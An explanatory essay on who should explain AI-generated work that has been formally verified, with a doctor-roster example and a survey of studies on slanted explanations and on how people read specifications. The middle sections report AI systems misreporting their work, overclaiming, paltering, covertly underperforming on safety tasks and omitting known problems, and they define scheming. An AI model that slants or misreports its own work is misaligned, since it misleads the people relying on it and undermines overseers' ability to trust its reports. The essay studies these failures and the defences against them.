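# Who Should Explain a Verified AI Output: Separating the Explainer from the Generator

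## What can an explanation still distort once a proof has been checked?

A verified AI output is a mathematical proof, computer program, plan or other work that an AI model has produced and separate software has checked mechanically against an exact requirement. AI models now write proofs and code faster than people can read them, and some results, including the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are too long for anyone to read. A mechanical check lets people rely on such work without trusting the model that made it.

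People who use verified work still need someone to explain it. A mathematician wants to know which theorem a proof establishes and why it matters. A hospital manager with a new staffing plan wants to know what the plan assumes and whether a different one would have done as well. Usually the model that did the work also answers these questions, in ordinary prose that the mechanical check does not cover, so a model can deliver flawless work and still mislead the people who use it.

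The *artifact* is the proof, program, plan or design, and the *generator* is the AI model that produced it. The generator is not trusted to describe its own work fairly. The *checker* is a simple program that confirms that the artifact satisfies a *formal statement*. A formal statement is an exact claim, together with the definitions and assumptions it rests on. For software, programmers call this the specification. The *commentary* is the natural-language text that comes with the artifact, which the checker does not check. Commentary has *slant* when it misleads through selection, emphasis or framing, which it can do even if every sentence is true.

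*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, builds a working method on this separation. In their demonstration, a user asks Anthropic's model Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime and keeps refusing to take its answers on trust. Claude first writes and runs a short program that tries every possible divisor up to the square root, and answers yes. When the user presses further, Claude produces a Pratt certificate, a set of numbers that lets anyone confirm primality with modest arithmetic. The user then asks why such a certificate proves anything. Claude explains, a step that Bowers and Ludäscher concede is open to ambiguity and hallucination. The last step is a machine-checked formal proof, which puts the number's primality beyond doubt but does not make the explanation any more trustworthy.

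### What the checker guarantees

Microsoft developed Lean, a programming language, in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and people soon used it to check mathematical proofs too. Lean's kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic. Its small size helps because people have to trust it. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

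According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in everything the file imports. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Three axioms are standard and harmless. Any other deserves a close look, because a false axiom can undermine every proof that uses it. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, and a single command lists them. If an author fills a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", the editor still shows blue check marks next to a later theorem that depends on the unfinished one, but the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom.

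The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for checking both. A trusted person writes a file containing only the theorem statement, and the untrusted party submits a proof separately. A tool named comparator then confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one exactly, including the definitions it uses, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and, in its strictest mode, that several independently written kernels accept it. Users must still trust, among other things, that the trusted file contains no human error or "misleading presentation of the theorem statement". Lean can establish that a statement follows from its premises, but not that it is the statement anybody meant.

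Proofs about software and plans are conditional in the same way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and verified checkers accept or reject the answers that other programs give. The guarantee holds relative to the specification and to a manifest, a list of everything users must still trust. Philipp writes that the specifications matter most and that no tool can check them. For systems that act on the physical world, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A proof about such a system holds relative to that description, so a plan with a sound proof can still fail if the description is wrong.

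### A roster that passes

Many different outputs can satisfy the same formal statement. In an invented example, three doctors, A, B and C, have to cover twelve nights in a hospital. The formal statement requires that exactly one doctor works each night and that nobody works two nights running. Any of the three can work the first night, and either of the two who did not work the previous night can take each of the remaining eleven, so 3 × 2<sup>11</sup> = 6,144 rosters satisfy the statement.

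The generator delivers one of them. A and B alternate for the first eleven nights and C takes the twelfth, so A works six nights, B five and C one. The commentary describes the roster as one that "covers every night and protects everyone's rest". This is true, because every night has a doctor and nobody works two nights in a row, which is the only kind of rest in the formal statement.

But the plain rotation A, B, C, repeated four times, would also pass, and it gives each doctor four nights. Of the 6,144 rosters, 1,092 split the nights 4-4-4 and 132 split them 6-5-1 in some order. How to split the nights is a *free choice*, a feature of the artifact that the formal statement leaves open and the generator therefore decides. A manager who reads only the commentary has no reason to suspect that the generator made this choice.

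### Five distortions

A generator could describe the same roster in worse ways than the mild sentence in the example. It helps to distinguish these because they call for different defences.

| Distortion | What the commentary might contain | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating what was proved | "The checker has confirmed that this roster is fair." | The formal statement has no rule about fairness. |
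| Dropping an assumption | "Night cover is guaranteed for all twelve nights." | The guarantee assumes that each doctor can work on the assigned nights. One illness breaks it. |
| Hiding that alternatives exist | "Here is a roster that meets your rules", and nothing more | The manager never learns that a 4-4-4 roster would pass too. |
| Presenting a free choice as forced | "Because of the rest rule, A has to take six nights." | The rule forces no such thing. |
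| Inflating importance | "This solves a very hard scheduling problem." | Anyone can fill in such a roster by picking, each night, a doctor who did not work the night before. |

The third and fourth distortions leave the manager with much the same false picture. The third hides the alternatives by leaving them out, which requires no false statement, whereas the fourth presents the choice as forced, which is a claim that somebody could refute.

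In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use *paltering* for literally true statements that mislead, such as praise of a fund's strong past returns that omits its high risks. The sentence about everyone's rest misleads in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on how AI research agents misreport numbers, shows that silence about alternatives also happens in practice. In its InnovationEval test, agents ran many near-identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for selection that went beyond the task's rules.

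A checker that reads only the artifact catches none of the five, but it could catch some of them if somebody first translated the commentary into formal claims. "Fair" might become "each doctor works four nights", and the delivered roster fails that test. "A has to take six nights" becomes the claim that every passing roster gives A six nights, which the 4-4-4 rotation refutes. The claim that cover is guaranteed, stated without a condition about availability, has no proof, so the checker would reject it.

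Hidden alternatives are harder to catch, because an explanation that omits them makes no claim about them for the checker to reject. The checker can confirm that a second roster passes, but only if someone thinks to ask for one. It cannot assess importance at all, because whether a result is deep, useful, or worth a manager's attention is a judgement about people's purposes that no formal statement settles.

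Translating the commentary into formal statements can also distort it, because formal statements often fail to match what people intended. Somebody has to decide, for example, that "fair" means four nights each, when it might equally mean fair over a year, or fair to the doctor with small children.

### Why a generator might slant its commentary

The evidence that models misdescribe their own work comes mostly from coding and file review, where no proof checker verifies the result, so it applies to verified artifacts only by analogy. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real sessions between programmers and coding agents (AI models that carry out programming tasks by themselves). They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In one session, an agent reported that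 it had repaired a database, but its repair routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and used the logs to check which files had reached each model. In 67.9% of runs, the model missed at least one file completely. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either described the review as complete or did not mention the gap.

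Given a suitable specification, a proof checker would have stopped the broken database repair, but it would not have checked the report. Yang and colleagues point out that successful work can also be reported inaccurately.

One likely cause is training that rewards approval. Developers commonly tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Liang and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated shop, where an assistant had information about the products and the buyer could see only the prices. After tuning, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Paltering rose by 57.8%. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the buyer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%. The model's claims no longer matched its internal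 estimates of what was true, though the estimates themselves had not deteriorated in the same way. Of the four habits measured, paltering also became the one that most worsened buyers' decisions. The models were small and are now old (Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b), so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact rates.

Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had similar habits of overselling their work and playing down problems. It attributes this mostly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. A developer can reward a proof based on the checker's verdict, but has to reward the commentary based on someone's impression of it. If the essay is right, training therefore pushes the model to impress in the commentary, the one part that nobody checks.

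A generator might also have its own goals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and measures it through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. Commentary slanted to serve such an agenda would fit the definition well.

Clear cases outside of tests are hard to find. The closest is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reported nonexistent obstacles while working on safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were labeled safety research and about 16% when they were labeled capabilities, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In one case from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the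 same study, the model left requested data out of an export and chose not to mention the omission in its summary. OpenAI found no evidence that the behavior was strategic and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. The system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists OpenAI's next models as more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Whoever deploys the model can also push it to distort an explanation, through the standing instructions in its system prompt. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knows to be false when the deployer asks it to in the system prompt.

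Some slant is also just error. A model can misread its own proof or lose track of an assumption halfway through a long task. From the outside, these errors often look the same as slant from other causes. Redwood Research acknowledges in its essay that in many of its examples it is unclear whether the model's motives or its abilities are at fault, and Philipp writes that the data from the verification system cannot separate honest error from gaming.

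Safeguards can work without establishing whether the generator was careless or meant to mislead. Philipp designed the system to withstand both. Smyth and colleagues likewise define an overclaim by comparing the report with the log, without inferring intent. Whatever led the generator to omit the 4-4-4 rotation, the hospital manager needs to learn about it from another source or through a question that the generator cannot skip. Motive does affect how hard safeguarding is, since only a deliberately deceptive generator will look for ways around a safeguard. That is a reason to test safeguards against deliberate deception.

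### Four countermeasures and two yardsticks

People can read the formal statement themselves and set the commentary aside. A separate model can serve as the *explainer*, the person or model that writes the account people rely on, and work from the formal statement and the artifact. An adversarial *critic*, a person or model assigned to find faults and omissions, can review the commentary. Or a standard *report form* can replace free prose with fixed fields, such as assumptions and alternatives, that every description must include.

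Two measures apply to all four. *Understanding kept* is how much readers can correctly say afterwards about what the artifact does, what it depends on, and what it leaves open. *Manipulation blocked* is how well a countermeasure stops slanted explanations from changing readers' beliefs and decisions. Few experiments have measured either one on verified artifacts, so most of the numbers come from other tasks and should be applied here with some care.

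Preventing slant can conflict with helping the manager understand the result. Deleting the commentary removes all of its slant but leaves the manager with a string of twelve letters and no idea what the checker confirmed. A fluent commentary may teach the manager both rules perfectly and still lead the manager to approve a 6-5-1 split that they would have refused if they had also seen the 4-4-4 rotation.

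## How far can a slanted explanation move its readers?

The hospital manager might find a slanted commentary convincing and still ask for a different roster. People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how they act on it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which a model turned technical accounts of AI predictions into stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the technical accounts in at least 90% of cases, but the stories did not change how often readers' decisions agreed with the AI's. Experiments that record readers' decisions, or at least their beliefs before and after reading, are therefore more useful here than ratings of how convincing an explanation sounds.

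The kind of slant an experiment uses also matters. A false explanation contains a wrong claim or a faulty inference, like the claim that A has to take six nights. A true but selective explanation, like the sentence about everyone's rest, misleads only by omission.

### Persuasive explanations of predictions

Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online and asked each to judge 20 cases. Half read facts about secondary-school students and predicted whether each student would pass a course. The other half judged whether people in old US census records earned more than $108,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered a prediction on every case and was right between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time.

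One group of eighty participants saw only the prediction. Three other groups of eighty also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write neutrally for one group, persuasively for another, and in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third. After each decision, participants learned the right answer.

In one sample case, the model predicts that a 28-year-old executive who works 28 hours a week is a high earner. The neutral explanation lists her job, her degree and her investment gains, and adds that executives often receive bonuses that make up for short hours. The propaganda version describes her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and calls the short week a strategic choice.

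Accuracy did not change measurably as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had expected it to fall. The match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not change measurably either. The type of explanation did affect reliance, the share of cases in which people followed the AI, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People relied on the AI significantly more with a neutral explanation than with a bare prediction (p = 0.03). The persuasive explanations had a weaker effect that was not significant, and the propaganda had an even weaker one.

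The plainest explanations therefore had the clearest effect, so readers may struggle to spot slanted commentary by its tone. Even the neutral explanation of the executive's income supports only one answer, because the researchers asked the model to explain its prediction but not to give reasons against it.

Explanations led people to follow a mostly correct AI more often, but the study found no gain in accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often in every case. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy where the AI is right and lose 1.5 where it is wrong, for a net gain of two points, which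 a study of this size could easily miss. The flat accuracy therefore does not show that the explanations were harmless. The researchers had not planned to test for the loss of discernment, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Other exploratory results weakly support the same conclusion. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw a prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% for persuasive explanations and 23.8% for propaganda. This difference was not statistically significant. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the propaganda.

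The experiment tested persuasive style, not deliberate falsehood or omission. Every explanation argued for the model's prediction, and none tried to steer participants towards an answer the model had rejected, as advisers in consultancy experiments sometimes must. Participants also got constant feedback about when the AI was wrong, which a manager with a new roster does not get.

### False explanations

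Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately used deceptive explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise each rating. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason. To produce the deceptive reasons, the researchers had the older model GPT-3 complete the phrase "This is FALSE because" for true headlines and "This is TRUE because" for false ones, and they kept the most relevant and least repetitive results.

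A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, making each effect a little over 40% larger.

Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise simply because honest feedback often confirms what a reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move.

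Readers believed a false headline 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its own verdict than when the explanation did, so some people evidently noticed the missing step. This effect was not reliable for true headlines, and higher scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

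Every deceptive explanation in this experiment defended a wrong verdict, which the checker would have rejected for a verified artifact. The nearest equivalent is a false reason attached to a correct verdict, such as when a roster passes and the commentary adds that A has to take six nights. Danry and colleagues did not test that combination, and they measured beliefs rather than decisions, but their results are still the best available indication of how much a plausible false reason can add to a verdict's effect on readers.

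### Summaries that change the emphasis

Summaries come closer to selective truth because they have to leave things out. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had AI models summarize texts such as product reviews and news interviews, and found that the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a long tablet review. The customer enjoys the tablet "most of the time" and praises its speed and weight, but complains about storage and finally returns it. The summary keeps the complaints, the return and some praise for the apps, but omits the praise for speed and weight and the general enjoyment. An automatic classifier rated the review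 neutral and the summary negative. Nothing in the summary is false, and one could argue that it is fair, since the customer did return the tablet. A count of changed labels is therefore only a rough count of misleading summaries.

Seventy people then read either original reviews or AI summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes, such as negative reviews that came out positive. In the earlier version's tests on Amazon reviews, only about 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review positive. The 32-point gap therefore shows how much a rare, badly skewed summary can sway readers. The reported result also does not separate summaries that left things out from summaries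 that got things wrong.

Two other analyses measured only the text, not its effect on readers. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews inflated sentiment most for low-rated hotels, where a warning would be most useful. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models' news summaries contained more framing than human-written ones, even on science and public health.

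In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the slant more tightly. By hand, they reversed the judgments in Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products, so that praise for a camera's battery life became a complaint. Their 278 participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary and four real reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first.

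Attitudes moved towards the summary by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and willingness to buy by 0.61. Attitudes moved an estimated 0.89 points when people read the summary first, but only 0.39 when they had already read the reviews. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful throughout, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so asking readers whether a commentary swayed them is not a reliable way to tell if it did.

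A summary that reverses a judgment contradicts the reviews rather than leaving something out, so someone who went on to read them could see that the summary was wrong. But if reading order also matters for verified work, the manager would do better to read the rules and the roster before the commentary.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics, with either no AI summary, one that stressed benefits, or one that stressed harms. Compared with no summary, the benefit version moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and the harm version by 0.27 in the other direction. Both effects are small by the usual conventions. Only the harm version clearly changed what people intended to do (0.21) and which policies they supported (0.23). This experiment is closer than the reversed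 product summaries to the case of a true but selective summary, which lists real benefits and omits real harms. However, it varied the summary's overall stance and did not isolate the effect of omission.

Ordinary summaries can have even smaller effects. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports a study in which average opinion was 3.47 after people read Wikipedia's account of history and 3.57 after they read a chatbot's default summary. But in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used models deliberately given a partisan bias made decisions that matched that bias, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

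### Winning by leaving facts out

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that shows most clearly how selecting facts can persuade without any falsehood. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The researchers set up the game so that the target initially prefers one proposal, would prefer a second if it knew everything, and will prefer the persuader's choice if it learns only two particular facts of the missing four.

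Suppose that, based on what the target knows, proposals A and B score 0 and C scores 1, so the target prefers C. The missing facts would add 2 to A's score, add 3 to B's and subtract 2 from C's. If the target learned all of them, B would win. But if a persuader reveals only the facts about A and C, the scores become 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and A wins.

OpenAI's model o3 outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, significantly so when the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. A generator is in roughly that position after a manager has described the problem to it at length. Against a program that responded only to relevant information, o3 did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric probably contributed to o3's success with people.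 The game therefore shows that selecting information can be enough to change a decision, but it doesn't measure how often selection alone changes a person's decision.

### Does a passed check make readers less wary?

None of these experiments used a verified artifact. Much of the harm they found came from people following mistaken predictions or believing false headlines. A checker removes errors of that kind, at least relative to the formal statement, but the manager still has to choose among thousands of rosters that all pass. The defences that readers showed are of little use for that choice, because they depend on noticing something false. Danry's participants discounted arguments that did not hold together, and Wang's sided with the reviews when a summary contradicted them. An account that merely omits the 4-4-4 rotation gives readers nothing false to notice.

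A passed check might also make matters worse by lending credibility to the commentary beside it. A manager who knows that the roster is correct may read the paragraph underneath less carefully, especially since the same model produced both. None of the studies here tests this conjecture.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who trusted AI more, and that trust also strengthened some effects of summaries stressing harms. If a passed check raises trust, it could therefore raise susceptibility too. In the headline experiment, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but trust did not increase the extra effect of adding one. If that pattern holds, a passed check would increase confidence in the verdict, where confidence is deserved,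 and leave the commentary about as persuasive as before. Both studies measured general trust in AI, not the effect of learning that a particular roster has passed.

A notice stating exactly what the checker confirmed, and that it did not examine the commentary, might instead make people read the commentary more sceptically.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give all participants the same 6-5-1 roster and tell half of them that a checker had passed it. Within each half, some people would get the commentary about everyone's rest, and others would get a version that also mentioned the 4-4-4 split. The researchers would then count how many people asked to see another roster. If the check reduced these requests mainly among people whose commentary left out the split, that would be the first real support for the conjecture.

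## Can people read the formal statement for themselves?

The simplest protection against slanted commentary is to ignore it and read the formal statement, so that nobody else chooses the emphasis. The statement is also usually far shorter than the proof. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics and computing papers that AI agents translated into Lean. Two of the translations are each well over 100,000 lines long. Lean checks the proofs, so a person only has to confirm that the definitions and theorem statements match the paper's.

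That is a much smaller job, but its size depends on how much of the short statement's meaning is in definitions elsewhere.

### Short statements, long definitions

Few formal statements are easier to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The proof is enormous, but the statement uses only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation. Readers can inspect all of these quickly, as Guu (2026) notes in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*.

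Guu's own theorem is much harder to read. Moonshine is an unexpected connection between the Monster, an enormous and exceptional symmetry group, and the j-invariant, a function from the theory of elliptic curves. The Lean version is three lines long. In words, the symmetry group of an object named Vnat is the same as MonsterGroup, and a certain function attached to Vnat equals the j-invariant minus 744.

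To understand those lines, a reader has to find out what Vnat is, whether jInvariant is the function mathematicians know by that name, whether the symmetries preserve all the structure they should, and whether MonsterGroup is the Monster. The answers are in two large, independently maintained code repositories. The repositories represent one key object differently, so Guu had to formally connect the two versions, and the reader has to check that connection too.

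A toy example in the same paper shows how a familiar name can hide an altered definition. Suppose a library defines IsPrime(*p*) to mean that *p* is prime and greater than 3. The library can then include a correct proof that every number satisfying IsPrime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes IsPrime in its ordinary sense will wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3.

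Lean doesn't check whether a name fits its definition, so it would accept the same proof if the library used an unrelated name. The names in a formal statement are therefore a kind of unchecked commentary in ordinary language, and a generator that writes the definitions can choose misleading names. It could define FairRoster to mean that every doctor works at least one night, and then prove that the 6-5-1 roster is a FairRoster. The stricter Lean procedure, in which a trusted person writes the theorem statement, prevents this if that person also writes or checks the definitions. It doesn't help in a project like EconCSLib, where AI agents write the statements.

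One of the two Moonshine repositories provides a milder, real case. It contains what Guu calls a qualitative version of the Conway–Norton conjecture, the original Moonshine claim. Conway and Norton specified a particular group for each class of elements in the Monster, but the formal version establishes only that suitable groups exist. A reader who recognized the two names and read no further could easily credit the repository with the whole conjecture.

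People can misread even school arithmetic in a formal statement. If someone writes 3/2 = 1.5 in Lean without specifying the kind of number, Lean may treat the numbers as whole and read the statement as 3/2 = 1, according to *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026). Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. In a roster specification, a rule that A's nights minus C's nights must equal zero looks like a demand for equal shares, but a roster that gives A one night and C six would pass because 1 − 6 = 0.

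### How accurately people read formal logic

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for rules about time. None had tested the claim on people, so the three researchers tested it themselves.

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which can express rules such as "stay out of this zone for the first ten seconds, and reach the target by the twentieth". The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and members of formal-methods research groups, who work on mathematical specification and proof. Each participant saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification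 would win the game for blue. The possible answers were yes; no, because no plan can satisfy the specification; and no, because some plan satisfies it but lets blue lose. Participants practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct answer.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33%, but always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

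Participants tended to err towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A hospital manager could easily make the same mistake by thinking of a sensible roster, confirming that the two rules permit it, and approving the rules without asking what else they permit.

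Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 who knew formal methods well were also highly confident, and their confidence did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. The others were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. An expert who has read a specification and feels sure about it may therefore be giving the manager less assurance than it seems.

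The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no measurable difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem. Complexity made no measurable difference either, although the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

The task was new to everyone, and a participant could understand each rule but still fail to work out what the rules allowed on a particular grid. The 45% therefore probably understates how well people understand individual rules. It is closer to a measure of whether they can foresee the consequences of a set of rules, which someone approving a specification has to do.

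Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested these skills separately using linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that describes sequences of states. Their interest began at a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew the language. The study's four rounds involved, in order, 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

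Students and researchers made similar errors. All three tasks produced errors, but writing formulas from English produced the most. Siu and colleagues report that participants tended to do well at translating formulas into English. They also reanalysed the sequence task, in which people scored higher than in the STL experiment but found it harder to recognize that a sequence broke a rule than that it satisfied one. The comparison with the STL experiment is loose, because the sequence task had only two possible answers and its participants had all studied LTL. Still, trained people seem to translate short formulas into English fairly well but have more trouble spotting violations.

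Older experiments with the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues summarize, are consistent with this. In one, students in a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another series, computer scientists trained in Z slipped into informal reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A roster specification is full of real-world things, so someone who knows hospitals may take "rest" to mean sleep when the rule only forbids working two nights in a row.

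Training might close the gap, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method, and found that people still had difficulty using formal logic to validate systems.

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how accurately people read specifications in Lean, or in Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing verified programs. In *SpecSyn* (2026), one of the nearest studies, 17 graduate students rated how well machine-written specifications helped them understand programs, but ratings are weak evidence when even experts are as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. In another, *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira et al., 2025), 14 students solved Dafny problems with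 and without ChatGPT. A third, *What's in a Proof?* (2025), is an observational study of experts writing proofs.

Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) did measure comprehension in *Viverra*. Their tool adds facts to an AI-written program after software has verified them for runs in which each loop repeats only a limited number of times. In a user study with 400 task completions, these facts improved people's understanding of the code. But Viverra first translates the facts into English comments, so the result supports giving readers verified facts more than giving them formal notation.

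*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) outlines an experiment that would come closer. Readers would answer questions about five specifications, each written both in Lean and in a rival formal language. One question per pair would have no answer in the specification, and one specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch people who answer from memory. Both checks suit this countermeasure because a reader of verified work has to notice what a statement leaves open and where it departs from what people expect.

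### Tools that shorten the reading

If people read formal statements slowly and miss things, giving them less to read makes sense. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Compass, a tool that reduces the amount to read for any chosen theorem.

A large Lean project is a network of theorems and definitions that depend on one another. Lean Compass keeps the definitions used in a theorem's statement, along with everything those definitions use, including in their bodies, because the body determines what a definition means. It also keeps every axiom. It drops lemmas that appear only in the proof, because Lean has already checked the proof and these lemmas cannot change what the theorem means. For the roster, it would keep the definition of rest and drop a lemma about counting nights that only the proof used.

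The theorem is guaranteed to have its intended meaning if the same is true of every item left on the list and of everything in Lean's standard library and Mathlib, the large community library of formal mathematics.

The savings vary enormously:

| Theorem | Items before pruning | Items left to read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, classical version | 1,963 | 5 |
| Construction of Brownian motion, a model of random movement | 227 | 14 |
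| Wick's theorem, from quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| One step (Wiles–Frey) in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 25 | 16 |
| A security result about digital signatures | 9 | 8 |

Pruning works best when most items in the network are lemmas. In three proof-heavy mathematics projects, it removed 94% to 99% of the items on average. In a cryptography project that was mostly definitions, it removed only 27%.

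Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only elementary notions, but the step towards it in the Fermat row rests on advanced definitions that pruning cannot remove. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true therefore has far more to read than one who wants to know only that it is true.

Fewer items should mean less work, but Yanahama and Sannai did not measure reading time, and one dense definition can take longer to read than ten easy ones. The tool also does not evaluate the items it selects. It would list IsPrime, but the reader would still have to notice the condition that *p* is greater than 3.

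EconCSLib uses a simpler method to shorten the reading, giving each paper a single interface file that contains only its definitions and theorem statements. A web page shows every Lean statement beside the original from the paper, and a human reviewer records whether the two match. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalized papers, four partial ones and 986,391 lines of Lean.

Garg reports that people have made little use of the review page, and that the project relies on AI models for most of the checking. Yet Garg finds that formalization errors are most common in this translation step. For example, an AI agent may add what it was supposed to prove to a theorem's assumptions without saying so.

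One theorem in the short file also relies on a definition of convexity from the shared library, so somebody has to check that definition too. Another entry defines Thompson sampling, a way of choosing among uncertain options by drawing a random guess of each one's value and picking the highest. Garg, who has published in this field but does not write Lean, finds it far from obvious whether the few lines of that definition capture the method. If a subject expert cannot confirm a definition that short, a hospital manager is unlikely to be able to confirm a longer one.

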